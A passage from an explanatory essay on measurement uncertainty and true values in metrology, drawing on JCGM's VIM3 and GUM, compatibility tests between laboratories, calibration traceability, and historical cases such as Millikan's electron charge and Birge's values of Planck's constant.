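Definitional uncertainty now accounts for 93 percent of the variance. Halving the calibration uncertainty was worthwhile when the sheet was uniform, but here it would reduce the total uncertainty only from 5.18 µm to 5.10 µm. Even a perfect micrometer would leave 5.0 µm. Taking readings at more places doesn't help either, because it gives a better estimate of how much the sheet varies but doesn't reduce the variation. JCGM says that any measurement that reaches this minimum uncertainty may count as the best possible measurement of the measurand.

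Leaving out this component can make compatible results appear to conflict. Suppose one laboratory measures 500 µm at the corner and another measures 506 µm in the middle, and both report an uncertainty of 1.35 µm. The results look hard to reconcile, though each may be correct for the place measured. JCGM warns that inadequate specification can lead to such discrepancies between laboratories that ostensibly measure the same quantity.

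Even when a quantity has several true values, other values are false. If no part of the sheet is thicker than 515 µm, a laboratory that reports 530 µm is wrong, no matter where on the sheet the customer wanted the thickness measured.

### One true value, several or none

The notes to VIM3's entry for true value, which JCGM calls *true quantity value*, describe the Error Approach and the Uncertainty Approach. In the older Error Approach, a quantity has a single, unknowable true value. In the Uncertainty Approach, it has a set of true values because its definition is incomplete, so a measurement can only assign an interval of reasonable values to the measurand. More information may narrow this interval, but not to a single value, because definitional uncertainty sets a minimum width.

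The notes also list approaches that drop true values altogether. The approach of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), as JCGM describes it in the introduction to VIM3, comes close. It describes a measurand by the range of measurement standards that would have given the same instrument reading, and doesn't use true values to describe the aim of measurement. For the sheet, the standards could be steel blocks of known thickness. The laboratory would report the thicknesses of all the blocks that give the same micrometer reading as the sheet.

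JCGM gives no preference to any of these approaches, and says it retained the concept of true value because it is commonly used and important. VIM3 allows a quantity to have more than one true value, and acknowledges that some metrologists prefer to do without the concept.

A set of true values is no easier to know than a single true value. JCGM calls the set unknowable "in principle and in practice", and a 2014 annotation gives as reasons that the measurement model may be incorrect and that someone may make a mistake while measuring. Both reasons also apply to a single true value. Using a set resolves the objection that nothing makes one thickness of the sheet truer than the others, but not the GUM's objection that true values are unknowable. A laboratory can estimate that the thicknesses have a spread of about 5 µm without knowing exactly which values belong to the set.

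The notes make an exception for fundamental constants, which VIM3 treats as having one true value. They give no reason, but the argument about the sheet suggests one. An electron has no corner or middle, and as far as physicists know, all electrons have the same mass, so "the mass of the electron" has the same value whichever electron is chosen.

For ordinary quantities, JCGM allows a measurand to be treated as having an "essentially unique" true value if its definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other components of uncertainty. The GUM treats measurands this way, which is why it can use the phrase "the value of the measurand" even though its annex describes a sheet with many values. Whether the sheet's thickness is essentially unique depends on the instrument as well as on the sheet. If the thickness varied by only 0.2 µm, the combined uncertainty would be 1.36 µm instead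 of 1.35 µm, and the laboratory could safely ignore the difference. But if the laboratory then bought an instrument with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 µm, the 0.2 µm variation would be the largest component, and the same sheet would no longer have an essentially unique thickness.

When the set is too wide to ignore, VIM3 says that the measured value is often an estimate of the average or median of the true values. This gives the laboratory a single target again, such as the average thickness of the sheet, but by aiming at the average the laboratory chooses one way of completing the customer's definition.

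### Does a fuller definition change the subject?

The GUM's remedy is to define the measurand more completely. If the customer asks for the thickness at the center, the standard uncertainty falls from 5.2 µm to 1.35 µm. JCGM describes this as obtaining a smaller uncertainty for "the quantity in question".

An obvious objection is that the thickness at the center is a different quantity from the thickness of the sheet, so a precise value for the center doesn't make the original request any less vague. Similarly, a precise reading of the temperature in Paris doesn't clarify what someone meant by "the temperature in France".

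VIM3 defines the measurand as the quantity *intended* to be measured, which partly answers the objection. If the customer meant the center all along and forgot to say so, the fuller definition states what they wanted, and the measurand hasn't changed. But if they had no particular place in mind, the objection seems correct. The laboratory has replaced a vague question with a precise one, and saying that it now knows the same thing four times as well would be misleading.

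The customer could complete the definition in several ways:

| Definition | What the laboratory does | Standard uncertainty | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness, no place named | ten readings at one place | 5.2 µm | someone with a rough need |
| Thickness at the center | ten readings at the center | 1.35 µm | someone who will cut a part from the center |
| Average thickness | one reading at each of 25 random places | 1.6 µm | someone who uses it to calculate the sheet's weight |

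A customer who wants the sheet to fit into a slot needs another quantity, the sheet's greatest thickness. The laboratory would have to search for the thickest place, and the uncertainty of its result would depend mostly on how thoroughly it searched.

Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is measurement uncertainty?* that most quantities we measure in daily life have some definitional uncertainty. They argue that it isn't usually appropriate to redefine these quantities just to give each one a unique true value, and that metrologists should instead adopt or develop mathematical tools that can handle several values. They add that perhaps only top laboratories can work exclusively with single-valued quantities. Kacker similarly complains that the coverage intervals in later JCGM documents do not apply to an ordinary measurand.

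### Who chooses the definition

Measuring the sheet more carefully won't tell the laboratory which definition to use. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) discusses the same difficulty for the diameter of a bore, a round hole in a machined part. If we define the diameter as whatever the measuring operation gives, the bore has several diameters, one for each position, and the definition is complete. If we keep the geometrical concept, only a perfect circle has a diameter, and no physical bore is perfectly circular. The definition is incomplete only because we apply a geometrical model to an object that doesn't quite fit it. Better machining would reduce the misfit but can't eliminate it, because matter consists of atoms.

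Mari notes that some standards define the diameter of a bore as the maximum inscribed diameter. But we could also define it as the average distance between opposite points, or even as the difference between the largest and smallest distances. He argues that the choice is a convention, but that a practical purpose keeps it from being arbitrary. Suppose we want to know whether a piston will pass through a cylinder. We can define the internal diameter of the cylinder as its smallest width and the external diameter of the piston as its largest. If the cylinder's diameter is greater, we predict that the piston will pass, and we can test that prediction by trying it.

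The trial can also show that a definition is bad. A Reuleaux triangle is a triangle with bulging sides that has the same width in every direction. A piston with this cross-section could measure 50 mm across however we turned it, but it would not pass through a round cylinder 51 mm across, because it would need one of nearly 58 mm. Under Mari's definitions, we would predict that it passes. For such a piston, the diameter of the smallest circle that encloses it would be a better definition.

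This suggests that whoever will use the result should decide how to define the quantity. VIM3 supports this view, stating that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity "commensurate with the intended use" of the result. In practice, a standards body often chooses one definition for everyone, and that definition may not suit an individual user's purpose.

A more detailed definition also takes more work to apply. A metal rod gets longer as it warms, and Mari describes two ways to deal with this. We can leave the temperature out of the definition and accept a larger uncertainty, or we can define the measurand as the length at 20 °C. A steel rod one meter long expands by about 12 µm per degree. If the workshop may be anywhere between 15 °C and 25 °C, the length varies by up to 60 µm either way, which gives a standard uncertainty of 35 µm for a rectangular distribution. With the fuller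 definition, a laboratory that measures the rod at 23 °C subtracts 36 µm. If it measures the temperature with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 °C, temperature contributes only about 1.2 µm of uncertainty to the length. But the laboratory now has to measure the temperature as well, and the rod's temperature also needs a definition, since one end may be warmer than the other.

### Quantities that a procedure defines

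A measuring procedure can also define the quantity. JCGM's example is Rockwell C hardness. A machine presses a tool called an indentor into a block of metal, and the operator averages the depths of five dents. The hardness is 100 minus that average, expressed in units of 0.002 mm. If the average depth is 0.072 mm, which is 36 units, the hardness is 64. Nobody can express hardness as a number without referring to a method like this, and different written standards define different scales.

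Hardness is defined as whatever the procedure gives, but it still has definitional uncertainty because no written procedure specifies every detail. Two machines can both comply with the procedure and make dents of different depths. In JCGM's calculation, the result of 64.0 has a standard uncertainty of 0.55. The largest component, 0.5, comes from the national standard machine together with the incomplete definition of hardness. Without that component, the uncertainty would be 0.24. The operator also can't strictly repeat a measurement, because every dent needs a fresh patch of metal, which may be slightly harder or softer.

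A laboratory's own machine can still measure hardness incorrectly. Its dents may be deeper than those the national standard machine would make in the same block, and the laboratory corrects for the difference. But if the national machine works as the written standard prescribes, it makes little sense to ask whether its results are too high, because there is no international machine to compare it with and no unit of hardness independent of the method.

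VIM3 classifies Rockwell C hardness as an ordinal quantity, along with the octane number of petrol and a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. We can rank ordinal quantities, but differences and ratios between them have no physical meaning, according to JCGM. The uncertainty of 0.55 is meaningful as a depth of 0.0011 mm, but it isn't obvious what it means as an amount of hardness.

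### The true score in psychology

In psychology, the true value depends even more completely on the procedure. Classical test theory treats a person's observed test score as a true score plus an error, which has the same form as Gauss's model, x = τ + ε. But *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, defines the true score as the expected value of the observed score, the average the person would get if they could take the same test over and over under identical conditions. Real people remember the questions, so Lord and Novick borrow a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which someone asks a man the same question repeatedly and washes his brain after each answer.

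With E standing for the expected value, the definition has an immediate consequence:

τ = E(x), so E(ε) = E(x) − τ = 0

Gauss had to assume that errors average to zero, but in classical test theory this is true by definition. In *Measuring the Mind* (2005), the psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that any constant bias then becomes part of the true score.

If we define the true mass of the steel weight as its expected reading on the balance that reads 30 mg too high, the true mass is 100.030 g instead of 100.000 g, and the balance has no bias. Similarly, a pupil may be good at arithmetic but get low marks on average because she has trouble reading the language of the test. Her low average is then her true score. A test with simpler wording would give her a different true score, and by this definition neither test would contain any systematic error.

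An advantage of this definition is that a true score exists whenever the observed scores have an average, without any assumptions about what goes on in the person's mind. Psychologists can then treat whether the test measures arithmetic as a separate question, which they call validity. This works as long as people remember to ask that question, but the name "true score" makes it easy to think that someone has already answered it.

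Rockwell hardness causes less confusion, because engineers who compare parts on the Rockwell scale know that they are comparing indentations. Most parents want to know what their child has learned, rather than the child's true score on one examination, which is the average mark the child would get over endless repetitions of it. Drilling pupils for that examination does raise their true scores on it.

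## Judging a result against a reference value or another result

A laboratory cannot look up a sheet's true thickness, whether the sheet has one true thickness or many. It therefore has to judge a result by comparing it with a value that people have agreed to rely on or with a result from another laboratory.

### Error relative to a reference value

Ehrlich shows that VIM2 defined error as the result of a measurement minus a true value of the measurand, while VIM3 defines it as the measured value minus a reference value. A reference value is a value that people use as a basis for comparing other values of the same kind of quantity. JCGM adds that it can be a true value, which is unknown, or a conventional value, which is known.

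VIM3 therefore keeps the older meaning of error and adds another. According to JCGM's entry for the term, *2.16 measurement error*, a laboratory knows the error if it compares its result with a conventional value or with a measurement standard (an object, device or procedure that serves as a reference) of negligible uncertainty. It doesn't know the error if the comparison is with a unique true value. In a 2014 annotation, JCGM warns that the term can have either meaning but not both at once.

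A known error is useful because it can be corrected, as with the balance that reads 30 mg too high. The laboratory couldn't find this offset from a hundred readings of the customer's steel weight alone, but it can by also weighing a mass standard. If the standard has a conventional value of 100.00347 g and a hundred readings of it average 100.033 g, the error is about +0.030 g. The laboratory can subtract this from the 100.030 g it got for the customer's weight and report 100.000 g. It doesn't need to know the exact true mass of either object to do this. However, any error in the standard's value carries over into the correction. If the standard is really 5 mg lighter than its certificate says, the corrected result will be 5 mg too high.

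A conventional value is one that people agree to give a quantity for a particular purpose. JCGM (2012), the corrected text of VIM3, notes that such a value is sometimes an estimate of a true value. Its example of the standard acceleration of free fall, 9.80665 m/s², isn't such an estimate. Objects near the ground accelerate at about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles, and these differences from the standard value aren't errors. Another of its examples, the conventional value of the Josephson constant, 483,597.9 GHz per volt, was an estimate of a real constant, which relates frequency to voltage in certain superconducting devices. The value that follows from the 2019 unit definitions is lower by about one part in ten million. Laboratories that used the conventional value could still compare their voltages very closely because they all used the same number.

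JCGM discourages the phrase "conventional true value", presumably because agreeing on a value doesn't make it true. VIM3 isn't entirely consistent about what measured values should be compared with. It defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to a true value, but trueness as the closeness of the average of infinitely many measured values to a reference value. The 2026 draft of the fourth edition removes this inconsistency by defining error, accuracy and trueness in terms of reference values, with true values as specific cases. ISO/IEC explain that this allows for "differing perspectives on the use of 'true value'". But it also makes the word "error" less informative, because someone who hears that a balance has an error of 2 mg has to ask what the 2 mg is relative to.

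### Calibration and traceability

The value on a certificate also comes from a measurement, so a laboratory needs some reason to trust it.

In VIM3, calibration has two steps. To calibrate a micrometer, a laboratory first measures steel blocks of known thickness and records the readings. In the second step, it uses these records to convert readings into results. For example, if the micrometer reads 2.003 mm on a 2.000 mm block, the laboratory can subtract 3 µm from readings near 2 mm. Both steps include the measurement uncertainties. JCGM distinguishes calibration from adjustment, which means changing the instrument so that it reads correctly. A calibrated micrometer may still read 3 µm too high, as long as the user knows this.

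Somebody also had to measure the blocks, with equipment that somebody had calibrated. A result has metrological traceability if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a stated reference and each calibration contributes to the uncertainty. With invented figures, a chain for the micrometer could look like this:

| Step | Uncertainty added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory measures a block with a laser | 0.02 µm | 0.02 µm |
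| Calibration laboratory compares its own block with that one | 0.05 µm | 0.054 µm |
| Factory calibrates its micrometer with the second block | 1.0 µm | 1.001 µm |

The uncertainty can only grow along the chain, though here almost all of it comes from the last step. If a result depends on several inputs, such as a voltage and a temperature, each input needs its own chain. JCGM recommends putting effort into each chain in proportion to how much that input contributes to the result.

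A chain can also start from a procedure. A laboratory can measure how much water a pipette delivers by weighing the water and using its density to calculate the volume. It needs standards for mass and temperature, but not a standard volume.

Traceability lets the customer check where a number came from, but JCGM points out that it doesn't ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that nobody made a mistake. A technician with flawless calibration records can still forget to wipe the oil off a block. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation therefore looks for a documented procedure, accredited technical competence and set intervals for recalibration, in addition to the chain of calibrations.

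Two results that are traceable to the same reference are *metrologically comparable*, even if they differ greatly in size. In JCGM's example, the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London are comparable if both are traceable to the metre.

### When do two results agree?

Suppose two laboratories measure another sheet, about 2 mm thick, at the same marked point and the same temperature. The first gets 2.0040 mm with a standard uncertainty of 1.35 µm. The second gets 2.0085 mm with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 µm. Both results are traceable to the metre, and they differ by 4.5 µm.

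JCGM's test for whether this difference is too large is called metrological compatibility. Two results x₁ and x₂ for the same measurand are compatible if

|x₁ − x₂| ≤ k · u(x₁ − x₂)

where k is a chosen number and the uncertainty of the difference comes from

u²(x₁ − x₂) = u₁² + u₂² − 2cov(x₁, x₂)

If the laboratories worked independently, the covariance is zero, and the uncertainty of the difference is √(1.35² + 1.5²), or 2.02 µm. With k = 2, the largest acceptable difference is 4.04 µm. The results are 4.5 µm apart, so they are incompatible.

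The two results would pass a looser test based on whether their intervals overlap. *(Measurement) compatibility* (2001), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines compatibility as "an adequate overlap" of the results' intervals but does not specify how much overlap is adequate. With k = 2, the first laboratory's interval runs from 2.0013 mm to 2.0067 mm and the second's from 2.0055 mm to 2.0115 mm, so they overlap by 1.2 µm. But for the thickness to lie in that overlap, the first result would have to be well below it and the second well above it. Two large errors in opposite directions are less likely than one large error alone, and JCGM's formula takes that into account.

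The outcome also depends on k. With k = 3, the limit would be 6.1 µm and the two results would be compatible. Kacker, Kessel and Sommer note in *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide to the Expression* that VIM3 gives no guidance on choosing k. The conventional value is 2, but they consider the choice largely a matter of agreement between the interested parties, who have to accept its economic consequences. A stricter limit leads to more disputes over good results but lets fewer bad ones through. If the distributions are normal and all the stated uncertainties are right, about one pair in 22 will fail the test at k = 2 by chance. JCGM calls a set of results compatible only if every pair passes. Results from ten laboratories make 45 pairs, so on average about two pairs would fail even if nobody had done anything wrong.

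When two results fail the comparison, something is probably wrong, but the failure doesn't show what. For a measurand thought to be constant, JCGM says that either a measurement was incorrect, perhaps because its stated uncertainty was too small, or the quantity changed between the measurements. The laboratories may also have measured different places on an uneven sheet. If the sheet had a definitional uncertainty of 5.0 µm, like the earlier one, the uncertainty of the difference would be 7.4 µm, so a difference of 4.5 µm would be unremarkable.

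It seems safer to say that compatibility means the evidence doesn't reveal a conflict than to describe it, as JCGM does, as the criterion for deciding whether two results refer to the same measurand. Three independent results of 2.000 mm, 2.002 mm and 2.004 mm, each with a standard uncertainty of 1 µm, show why JCGM's description can't be quite right. At k = 2, two of these results are compatible if they differ by no more than 2.8 µm. The 2.002 mm result is therefore compatible with both of the others, but they are incompatible with each other. If compatibility decided whether results had the same measurand, all three would have to share one, yet the first and third could not.

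A large uncertainty can hide a conflict between results. If a laboratory reported the sheet's thickness with an uncertainty of 50 µm, its result would be compatible with almost any competent measurement of the sheet. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) has a stronger concept, *metrological equivalence of measurement results* (2021), which requires that results be compatible and that each be acceptable for the same intended use. Someone who has to know the thickness to within 5 µm can then reject the laboratory's result even if it is compatible with all the others.

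### An error that both results share

Now suppose that the two laboratories calibrated their micrometers with the same steel block, and that 1.0 µm of each laboratory's uncertainty comes from the thickness of that block. The other components are independent. The covariance is then 1.0² = 1.0 µm², and

u(x₁ − x₂) = √(1.35² + 1.5² − 2 × 1.0) = 1.44 µm

The limit at k = 2 falls from 4.04 µm to 2.88 µm because any mistake about the block affects both results equally and can't explain a difference between them. A difference of 4.5 µm is therefore harder to attribute to measurement uncertainty.

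Because of the same cancellation, the test cannot detect an error in the block, however many times the two laboratories compare results. If the block is 3 µm thinner than its certificate states, the error adds 3 µm to both laboratories' results. Suppose the sheet is really 2.0010 mm thick and they report 2.0040 mm and 2.0050 mm. The results differ by 1 µm and are easily compatible, but both are too high. With a correct block, they would have been 2.0010 mm and 2.0020 mm, which also differ by 1 µm.

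The uncertainty each laboratory reports to its customer still includes the 1.0 µm from the block. But a customer who sees two certificates in close agreement may treat them as independent confirmation and trust the thickness more than either certificate justifies. Averaging the two results reduces the independent components but leaves the calibration component at 1.0 µm.

The same thing happens with JCGM's ten resistors, which share a standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 Ω. Suppose each comparison adds an independent uncertainty of 0.01 Ω. The correlation coefficient of any two calibrated values is

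r = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.01²) = 0.99

and the uncertainty of the difference between them is only √2 × 0.01, or 0.014 Ω. The laboratory can therefore show that the resistors match each other to within a few hundredths of an ohm. If the standard is off by 0.3 Ω, all ten values are off by 0.3 Ω and the resistors match just as well. Connecting them in series then gives a total that is wrong by 3 Ω. The shared error is invisible in the differences but grows in the sum.

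### Key comparisons

National laboratories have no higher laboratory in their own country to calibrate their standards, so they compare them with one another. Under the CIPM's Mutual Recognition Arrangement, they show that their standards are equivalent through *key comparisons*. IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results* (2021) describes how each laboratory's performance is expressed as a *degree of equivalence*, which consists of the deviation of the laboratory's standard from the comparison's reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation at about 95 percent confidence.

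Suppose four national laboratories weigh the same one-kilogram steel weight in turn and get independent results. They agree to use the mean of those results as the reference value, weighting each by 1/u² so that less uncertain results count for more. In this invented example, the reference value is 21.5 µg above one kilogram, with a standard uncertainty of 6.3 µg.

| Laboratory | Result, in µg above 1 kg | Standard uncertainty | Deviation from reference value | Expanded uncertainty of the deviation, k = 2 |
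|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 µg | −11.5 µg | 15.5 µg |
| B | 25 | 10 µg | +3.5 µg | 15.5 µg |
| C | 5 | 20 µg | −16.5 µg | 37.9 µg |
| D | 70 | 20 µg | +48.5 µg | 37.9 µg |

The uncertainty of each deviation again involves a covariance, because each laboratory's result is part of the mean. For Laboratory A, the standard uncertainty of the deviation is √(10² − 6.3²), or about 7.7 µg, and doubling the unrounded figure gives an expanded uncertainty of 15.5 µg. The deviations of Laboratories A, B and C are smaller than their expanded uncertainties. Laboratory D's deviation is larger, so its staff would have to look for the cause or state a larger uncertainty.

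The reference value may not be a sound basis for judging A, because Laboratory D's high result pulled it upward. Without D, the reference value would be 16.1 µg, and A's deviation would shrink from −11.5 µg to −6.1 µg. Some of A's apparent error was therefore due to D. The laboratories could agree to leave D out, but they would be doing so because D disagrees with the other three, which could all be wrong.

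To check whether the results as a whole scatter too much, laboratories commonly use a test that the physicist Raymond Birge proposed in 1932. They divide each deviation by the standard uncertainty of that result, square the quotients, add them up and divide by the number of results minus one. The answer should be near 1 if the results scatter about as much as their uncertainties imply. Here it is 2.7, and a value at least that large would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty.

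Kacker and colleagues consider it a misuse of standard uncertainties to use them in Birge's test. The test assumes that an uncertainty describes how far results would scatter if the laboratories repeated their measurements. A standard uncertainty under the GUM also includes uncertainty about corrections, which doesn't show up as scatter when measurements are repeated, and in top laboratories the random component is usually a very small part of the total. They recommend JCGM's compatibility test instead. However, for two independent results, Birge's test at the usual 5 percent level and the compatibility test at k = 2 lead to practically the same conclusion.

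Neither test can detect an error that all four laboratories share. If they had all calibrated their balances against a common standard that was 50 µg off, every result and the reference value would shift by 50 µg, and the four degrees of equivalence would not change.

### The top of the chain

A calibration chain leads back to the definition of a unit. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris, so the cylinder's mass was exactly one kilogram, with no uncertainty. Physics World explains that philosophers call this kind of definition stipulative because it gives a term meaning by linking it to something else, in this case the cylinder.

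Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies diverged by some tens of micrograms. Metrologists took seriously the possibility that the cylinder had lost material, even though by definition its mass was still exactly one kilogram and the copies had become heavier. If the cylinder had lost 50 µg, the mass of every other object, expressed in kilograms, would have risen by five parts in a hundred million without any change in those objects. This suggests that we can sensibly ask whether a standard has changed even when its value is fixed by definition.

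Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar puzzle when he claimed that we can't say the metal bar that once defined the metre is one metre long. Maguire and Maguire (2018), in *On the Measurability of Measurement Standards*, discuss one defence of this claim, that the bar can't be applied to itself because of its special status in the system. They reply that the bar's markings were arbitrary, but scientists developed its material, storage and use to make it as stable as possible, so that predictions would be more accurate. If they are right, a standard can do its job badly by being too unstable to support accurate predictions.

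The Earth's rotation was such a standard. According to NIST, it was the official reference for the second before 1967, although the Moon and movements of the Earth's outer shell can slow it down and speed it up. Physicists preferred to say that the Earth's rotation was irregular, because this made sense of everything else. But while the day defined the second, someone could have insisted that the Earth turned at a perfectly even rate and that clocks, the Moon and the planets all sped up and slowed down together.

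Since 2019, the definitions of all the basic units have relied on constants with fixed values. The speed of light in a vacuum, for example, is exactly 299,792,458 m/s, and NIST describes it as a measurand "defined to have a unique true value". If an experimenter times a flash of light over a measured distance and gets a slightly different speed, the error must be in the distance or the time. The cylinder near Paris that used to define the kilogram now has to have its mass measured like any other weight.

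The philosopher Eran Tal argues in *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2022) that this does not give measurement a perfectly accurate starting point. The second is defined exactly, as the time taken by 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation associated with a particular transition in an undisturbed caesium atom. No laboratory can produce such an atom, just as none can produce the ideal conditions in JCGM's speed of sound example. Real caesium atoms sit in magnetic fields and absorb heat from their surroundings, and both effects change the frequency. The people who run a caesium clock use a model to correct for these effects, but the corrections are uncertain, so no clock is exact.

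Tal argues that the definition of the second doesn't fully settle what "second" refers to. Idealised models connect the definition with actual clocks, and metrologists use those models to compare clocks with one another and judge the accuracy of each. At the top of the chain, they do much the same thing as the two laboratories with the sheet, checking whether results agree to within their uncertainties. The clocks will still agree if every model contains the same mistake.

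### The case that agreement and traceability are enough

Some of the approaches that JCGM lists go further than Tal and do without true values. The best argument for them is that laboratories discover their errors without comparing anything with a true value. The laboratory with the faulty balance discovered its offset by comparing the balance with a mass standard. Other laboratories compare two methods, or compare a result with a prediction that itself rests on earlier measurements. If metrologists stopped using the term "true value", they could still calibrate, correct and compare as before.

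Agreement also seems to be what most users need. Suppose one factory makes pistons and another makes the cylinders they fit into. If both factories use a standard block that is 3 µm off, so that every piston and every cylinder is 3 µm too wide, the gap between them is still as planned and the engine works. If only one factory switched to a correct block, the gap would be wrong. Similarly, a grain seller and buyer need their scales to agree for the price to be fair, however the kilogram is defined.

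A critic will object that laboratories can agree because they share an error, just as friends who set their watches by the same wrong clock agree about the time. The view can answer this by giving some agreement more weight than other agreement. The covariance term already distinguishes laboratories that share a block from those that don't. Two laboratories that weigh an object by different physical principles have fewer ways of being wrong together, so their agreement counts for more. Traceability records which standards each laboratory used, so other people can work out what the results have in common. A defender can also point to the cylinder that used to define the kilogram, because once we had compared everything else with it, there was no further fact about how many kilograms it really weighed.

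This is a strong argument, and it explains nearly all of a laboratory's routine work. But it doesn't easily explain the 1.0 µm that both laboratories included for their shared block. That component cancels when their results are compared, so it can't describe a possible difference between them. It most naturally describes how far both results might be from the thickness of the sheet, but a defender who rejects true values can't accept this. The defender can instead treat the 1.0 µm as a prediction about other comparisons. If a third laboratory measured the sheet using a different block, its result might differ from the first two by a few micrometres.

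This explanation works well when a third laboratory exists or someone could easily set one up. It is less convincing when every available method depends on the same standard or the same model. The laboratories would then be allowing for disagreement with results that nobody has obtained and perhaps nobody knows how to obtain. Someone who believes in true values can explain the allowance more simply by saying that the sheet has a thickness and everyone may be wrong about it.

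## Errors no one has noticed: the case for keeping true values

JCGM concedes in section D.5.1 of the GUM that a laboratory can follow every instruction, report a small uncertainty and still be far from the value of the measurand because of a systematic effect that nobody has recognised. The uncertainty indicates how near the result is likely to be to the best value consistent with present knowledge, and that value may not be near the measurand's. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) quotes a related passage, where JCGM says that a result is reliable only if there is "a sound basis for believing" that nobody has overlooked a significant systematic effect.

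*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives an example from LEP, a particle collider where physicists measured the mass of a particle called the Z boson. For the first five years, nobody considered the effect of local trains. Better monitoring then showed unexpected changes in the collider's magnetic field, and after a long investigation physicists traced them to current that leaked from an electric railway line and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe. A laboratory that suspects an offset in its balance can add a line for it to its uncertainty table, but before this discovery nobody at LEP had a reason to add a line for trains.

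People who believe in true values, often called realists, can build an argument on JCGM's concession. We understand the claim that all present results for some quantity agree and are all wrong. The obvious reading of "wrong" here is that the results differ from the value the quantity actually has. It can't mean that they differ from one another, since they agree, or from a reference value calculated from those same results. If so, agreement among results can't replace the concept of a true value.

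We can understand many claims that are never true, so the argument matters more in practice if physicists have actually agreed on wrong values.

### Six methods that depended on one charge

In 1929 Raymond Birge collected measurements of Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The results came from six methods, including the photoelectric effect, X-rays and the light that atoms emit. Grégis shows that the six results were consistent with one another and lay between about 6.53 and 6.57, in units of 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Birge's combined value was 6.547 with a probable error of 0.008, meaning he gave even odds that the true value was within 0.008 of his own. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.012. Physicists now use 6.626, which is nearly seven standard deviations higher.

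A large part of the explanation is that all six methods needed a value for the charge of the electron. The photoelectric effect, for example, gives only the ratio of h to that charge, so a physicist has to multiply by the charge to get h. The accepted value of the charge came from Robert Millikan, who had watched tiny charged drops of oil fall through air and rise in an electric field.

When a drop falls at a steady speed v₁, its weight equals the drag of the air:

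(4/3)πa³ρg = 6πηav₁

Here a is the drop's radius, ρ the density of the oil minus that of the air, g the acceleration of free fall and η the viscosity of air, which is its resistance to flow. The drops were too small to measure directly, so Millikan calculated a from this equation, which makes it proportional to √η. When a field of strength E makes the drop rise at speed v₂, its charge q follows from

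qE = 6πηa(v₁ + v₂)

Since the drop's radius a is proportional to √η, its charge q is proportional to η × √η, where η is the viscosity of air. Millikan's correction to the drag formula for very small drops hardly changes this. If the viscosity is 0.4 percent too low, the charge will be about 0.6 percent too low. In 1917 Millikan reported a charge of 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs and claimed an accuracy of about one part in a thousand. The present value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, six parts in a thousand higher. Later measurements showed that his value for the viscosity of air was too low by roughly the amount needed to explain the difference.

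Measuring more drops couldn't have revealed the error, because Millikan used the same viscosity for all of them. His most impressive check couldn't have revealed it either. He found that the charges on the drops were whole multiples of one smallest charge, which he took to be the electron's. But the wrong viscosity reduced every charge by the same factor, so they were still whole multiples of one smallest charge.

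Physicists found the error through a method that did not involve air. They measured the wavelength of X-rays with a finely ruled grating and used those X-rays to find the spacing of atoms in a crystal. They used the spacing to calculate the number of atoms in a given mass. They then calculated the charge of the electron from that number and the charge needed to deposit the same number of atoms in electrolysis. The result was higher than Millikan's.

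DuMond, who spent decades on such discrepancies, describes them geometrically. Each measurement depends on several unknown constants, so it limits their possible values to a surface in a space with one dimension per constant. Three surfaces may be enough to fix three constants at a point. Usually there are more measurements than constants, and the surfaces cross in a small region instead of at one point. If a new surface passes far from that region, at least one measurement is wrong. But comparing measurements can't reveal an error they all share, which is why Birge's six methods for h didn't reveal theirs.

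### How often results are further apart than they should be

Millikan's error in the electron's charge might have been unusual. To find out, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements and recommended values of the constants. Their surprise index is the percentage of 98 percent confidence intervals that miss the true value. Since nobody knows the true value, they substituted later results and counted a surprise when one was more than 2.3 of the earlier standard deviations away. If the uncertainties are well judged and the later results are much more precise, the index should be about 2 percent.

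Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists consistently underestimated their errors. They compare this with the overconfidence psychologists find when people estimate quantities that can be checked. In those experiments, typically 20 to 45 percent of the true values fall outside the ranges people had given as 98 percent certain.

Recommended values also tend to look more certain than they are because the physicists who compile them often discard results that don't fit, and the remaining results agree better than the full set did. Barry Taylor and two colleagues, who compiled such values in 1969, warned that this made the output look inviolate, and added, "Such confidence is not justified!" (quoted in Grégis).

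A much larger study doesn't depend on later values. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each of which at least five groups had measured independently. In effect, he applied JCGM's compatibility test to every pair of measurements of the same quantity, treating the two measurements as independent. The table gives differences as multiples of their standard uncertainty, so a pair more than 2 apart fails the test at k = 2.

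| Measurements | Pairs more than 2 apart | Pairs more than 5 apart | k needed to cover 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Key comparisons of national standards | 23% | 6.2% | 5.7 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

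Even in key comparisons, national laboratories fail the test about five times as often as they should. The excess is far greater for large differences. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one pair of results in a million would differ by more than 5 times the standard uncertainty of their difference, but about one in 16 does. *Systematic errors in physical constants*, an earlier article in *Physics Today*, says that the errors laboratories calculated had "no more to do with the real errors than the neatness of the laboratory".

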